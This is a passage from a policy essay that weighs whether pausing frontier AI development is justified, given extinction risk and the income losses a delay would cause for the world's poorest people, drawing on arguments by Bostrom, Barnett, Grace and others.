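All of these thresholds assume that a pause makes AI safer, and critics' strongest objection is to that assumption. In the scheme set out by Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, safe development needs three things: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how dangerous a new system is, and the ability to hold back AI development. This is why a pause alone is worth little. If nobody uses the time to make systems safer or to learn how dangerous they are, the world faces the same risk a year later.

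A pause could also make things worse, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries. If the rules exempted national security, work could move into military programmes with less oversight. Parties to an international deal might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. Progress might speed up dangerously once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might leave the public unwilling to support another one when it was needed. Some critics add that safety researchers learn most from the strongest models and would spend the pause studying weaker ones.

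The break-even rule uses a pause's average effect on the risk. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by three percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by two. On average it lowers the risk by one point. That is too little to justify the pause on Latham-Proença's full figures, but more than thirty times the reduction needed under the middle estimate of extreme poverty. A pause with a 30% chance of lowering the risk by three points and a 70% chance of raising it by two would raise it by half a point on average, and would be a mistake even if poor people lost nothing. For most plausible estimates of what poor people would lose, whether a pause is justified depends on whether it lowers the risk on average.

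The danger from rivals depends on how a pause is designed. A pause by one company would do little if the others carried on. A pause by American companies alone would give up part of their lead over Chinese ones, which is President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown. The plan that Lifland's group favours, a US pause followed by a deal with China, at least tries to address this, but is much harder to achieve than a 14-day waiting period. Weak measures would do little good or harm.

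The opposite worry is that a pause would last too long. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, wrote in 2023 that there was a 10% to 50% chance of society restricting advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Temporary bans sometimes do last. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months and went on to phase out nuclear power. Other bans have ended, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Barnett thinks a pause that waited for proof of safety might never end, because nobody could prove an AI system safe. He also thinks enforcing a pause for decades would probably require a global police state.

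In a later essay, Barnett compares pausing AI with pausing electricity in 1880. If AI comes to drive most growth, stopping it would stop most progress on everything else, including whatever would have helped the poor. When a reader replied that today's models would go on improving robots, he noted that many pause proposals would restrict chips, which robot developers also need. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that existing AI would keep spreading during a pause, though rules that limited only the largest training runs would largely avoid the problem. Barnett also objects to treating human extinction as the end of everything valuable, since AI systems might carry on. Someone who agrees might put less weight on future humans, but extinction would still kill the 8.3 billion people alive now.

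wolajacy, writing on the web forum LessWrong, argues that now may be the best chance humanity ever gets. On this account two forces drive AI, the steady improvement of chips and a rush of investment. The rush feeds on its own momentum, so a pause would end it, and restarting would be difficult. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

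The break-even rule can include the chance that a pause becomes permanent. In Bostrom's model, people alive today lose nearly as much from never getting superintelligence, about 1,360 years of life each, as from extinction. So for each percentage point of probability that a pause becomes permanent, it must cut the risk of extinction by almost one extra point. If Barnett's lowest guess of 10% applied to a one-year pause, the pause would have to lower the risk by about ten points, and few people think one year could do that. The required reduction is smaller if AI's benefits are smaller. If successful AI would only make life twice as good, a permanent halt would be half as bad as extinction, and the pause would have to lower the risk by five extra points.

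Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,500 researchers, thinks that AI development, if stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). If the technology is so good, she writes, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry that it would never restart to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" beside those of too little.

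Grace's argument is stronger, at least for short pauses. Barnett argues that any country could grow enormously rich by breaking a ban. If so, a ban is unlikely to last, and the people who expect AI to be most valuable should also expect the strongest pressure to resume. A fixed end date, or a test that a system could actually pass, would help ensure that a pause ends. An AI winter of several years is more plausible than a permanent halt, and the loss to the poor would grow in proportion to its length. In the middle case, a five-year delay would still break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.15 percentage points.

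### Who takes the risk and who gets the gain

Extinction would kill everyone, rich and poor, and about one in ten of the dead would have been living in extreme poverty. The gains from AI would be shared much less evenly. On Latham-Proença's figures, extremely poor people would bear only about 1% of the income loss that a year's delay would cause in developing countries. The owners and employees of AI companies stand to gain most from faster progress, but they face the same risk of extinction as a family in Kinshasa that may wait ten years for any benefit.

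Poor people nonetheless have a larger stake in the gains than a count of dollars implies. The 1.4-point bar comes from dividing a benefit that goes to 5.4 billion people in poorer countries by the lives of all 8.3 billion people. If only the people of those poorer countries are counted, the bar in Latham-Proença's scenario is 2.1 points. A rich country would be wrong to settle the question by consulting only its own citizens, who already live long and comfortable lives and could wait.

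Both sides in this dispute speak for people who have no part in the decision. The companies and their governments, mostly in the United States and China, will choose the pace of AI development, and voters in Malawi or Burundi can't remove them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and answers to neither AI companies nor national governments. If organisers chose a thousand members by lottery from the whole world, about a hundred would be living in extreme poverty. Members would hear evidence on both the risk and the gains before deciding, unlike respondents to an opinion poll.

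Polls that ask whether people feel excited or worried about AI can't settle the matter either. Someone can like a farming app and still refuse to accept a 5% chance of death in exchange for the next model. A useful survey would ask people about the trade directly, for example whether they would wait a year for a higher income if waiting made a disaster slightly less likely. It would also have to reach people without phones, who are among the poorest. Jones's prediction that the poor would take bigger gambles comes from a formula and from what Americans pay to avoid danger, with no data from people in Malawi.

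Commentators from poorer countries disagree with one another, and not all of them want AI developed quickly. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that AI leaders may back a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

Compensation would ease the problem of consent. If rich countries chose a one-year pause and paid the roughly $70 billion needed to make up the expected loss in the middle case, poor people would get the lower risk without the loss. If rich countries chose speed instead, they could not compensate people who died in a catastrophe.
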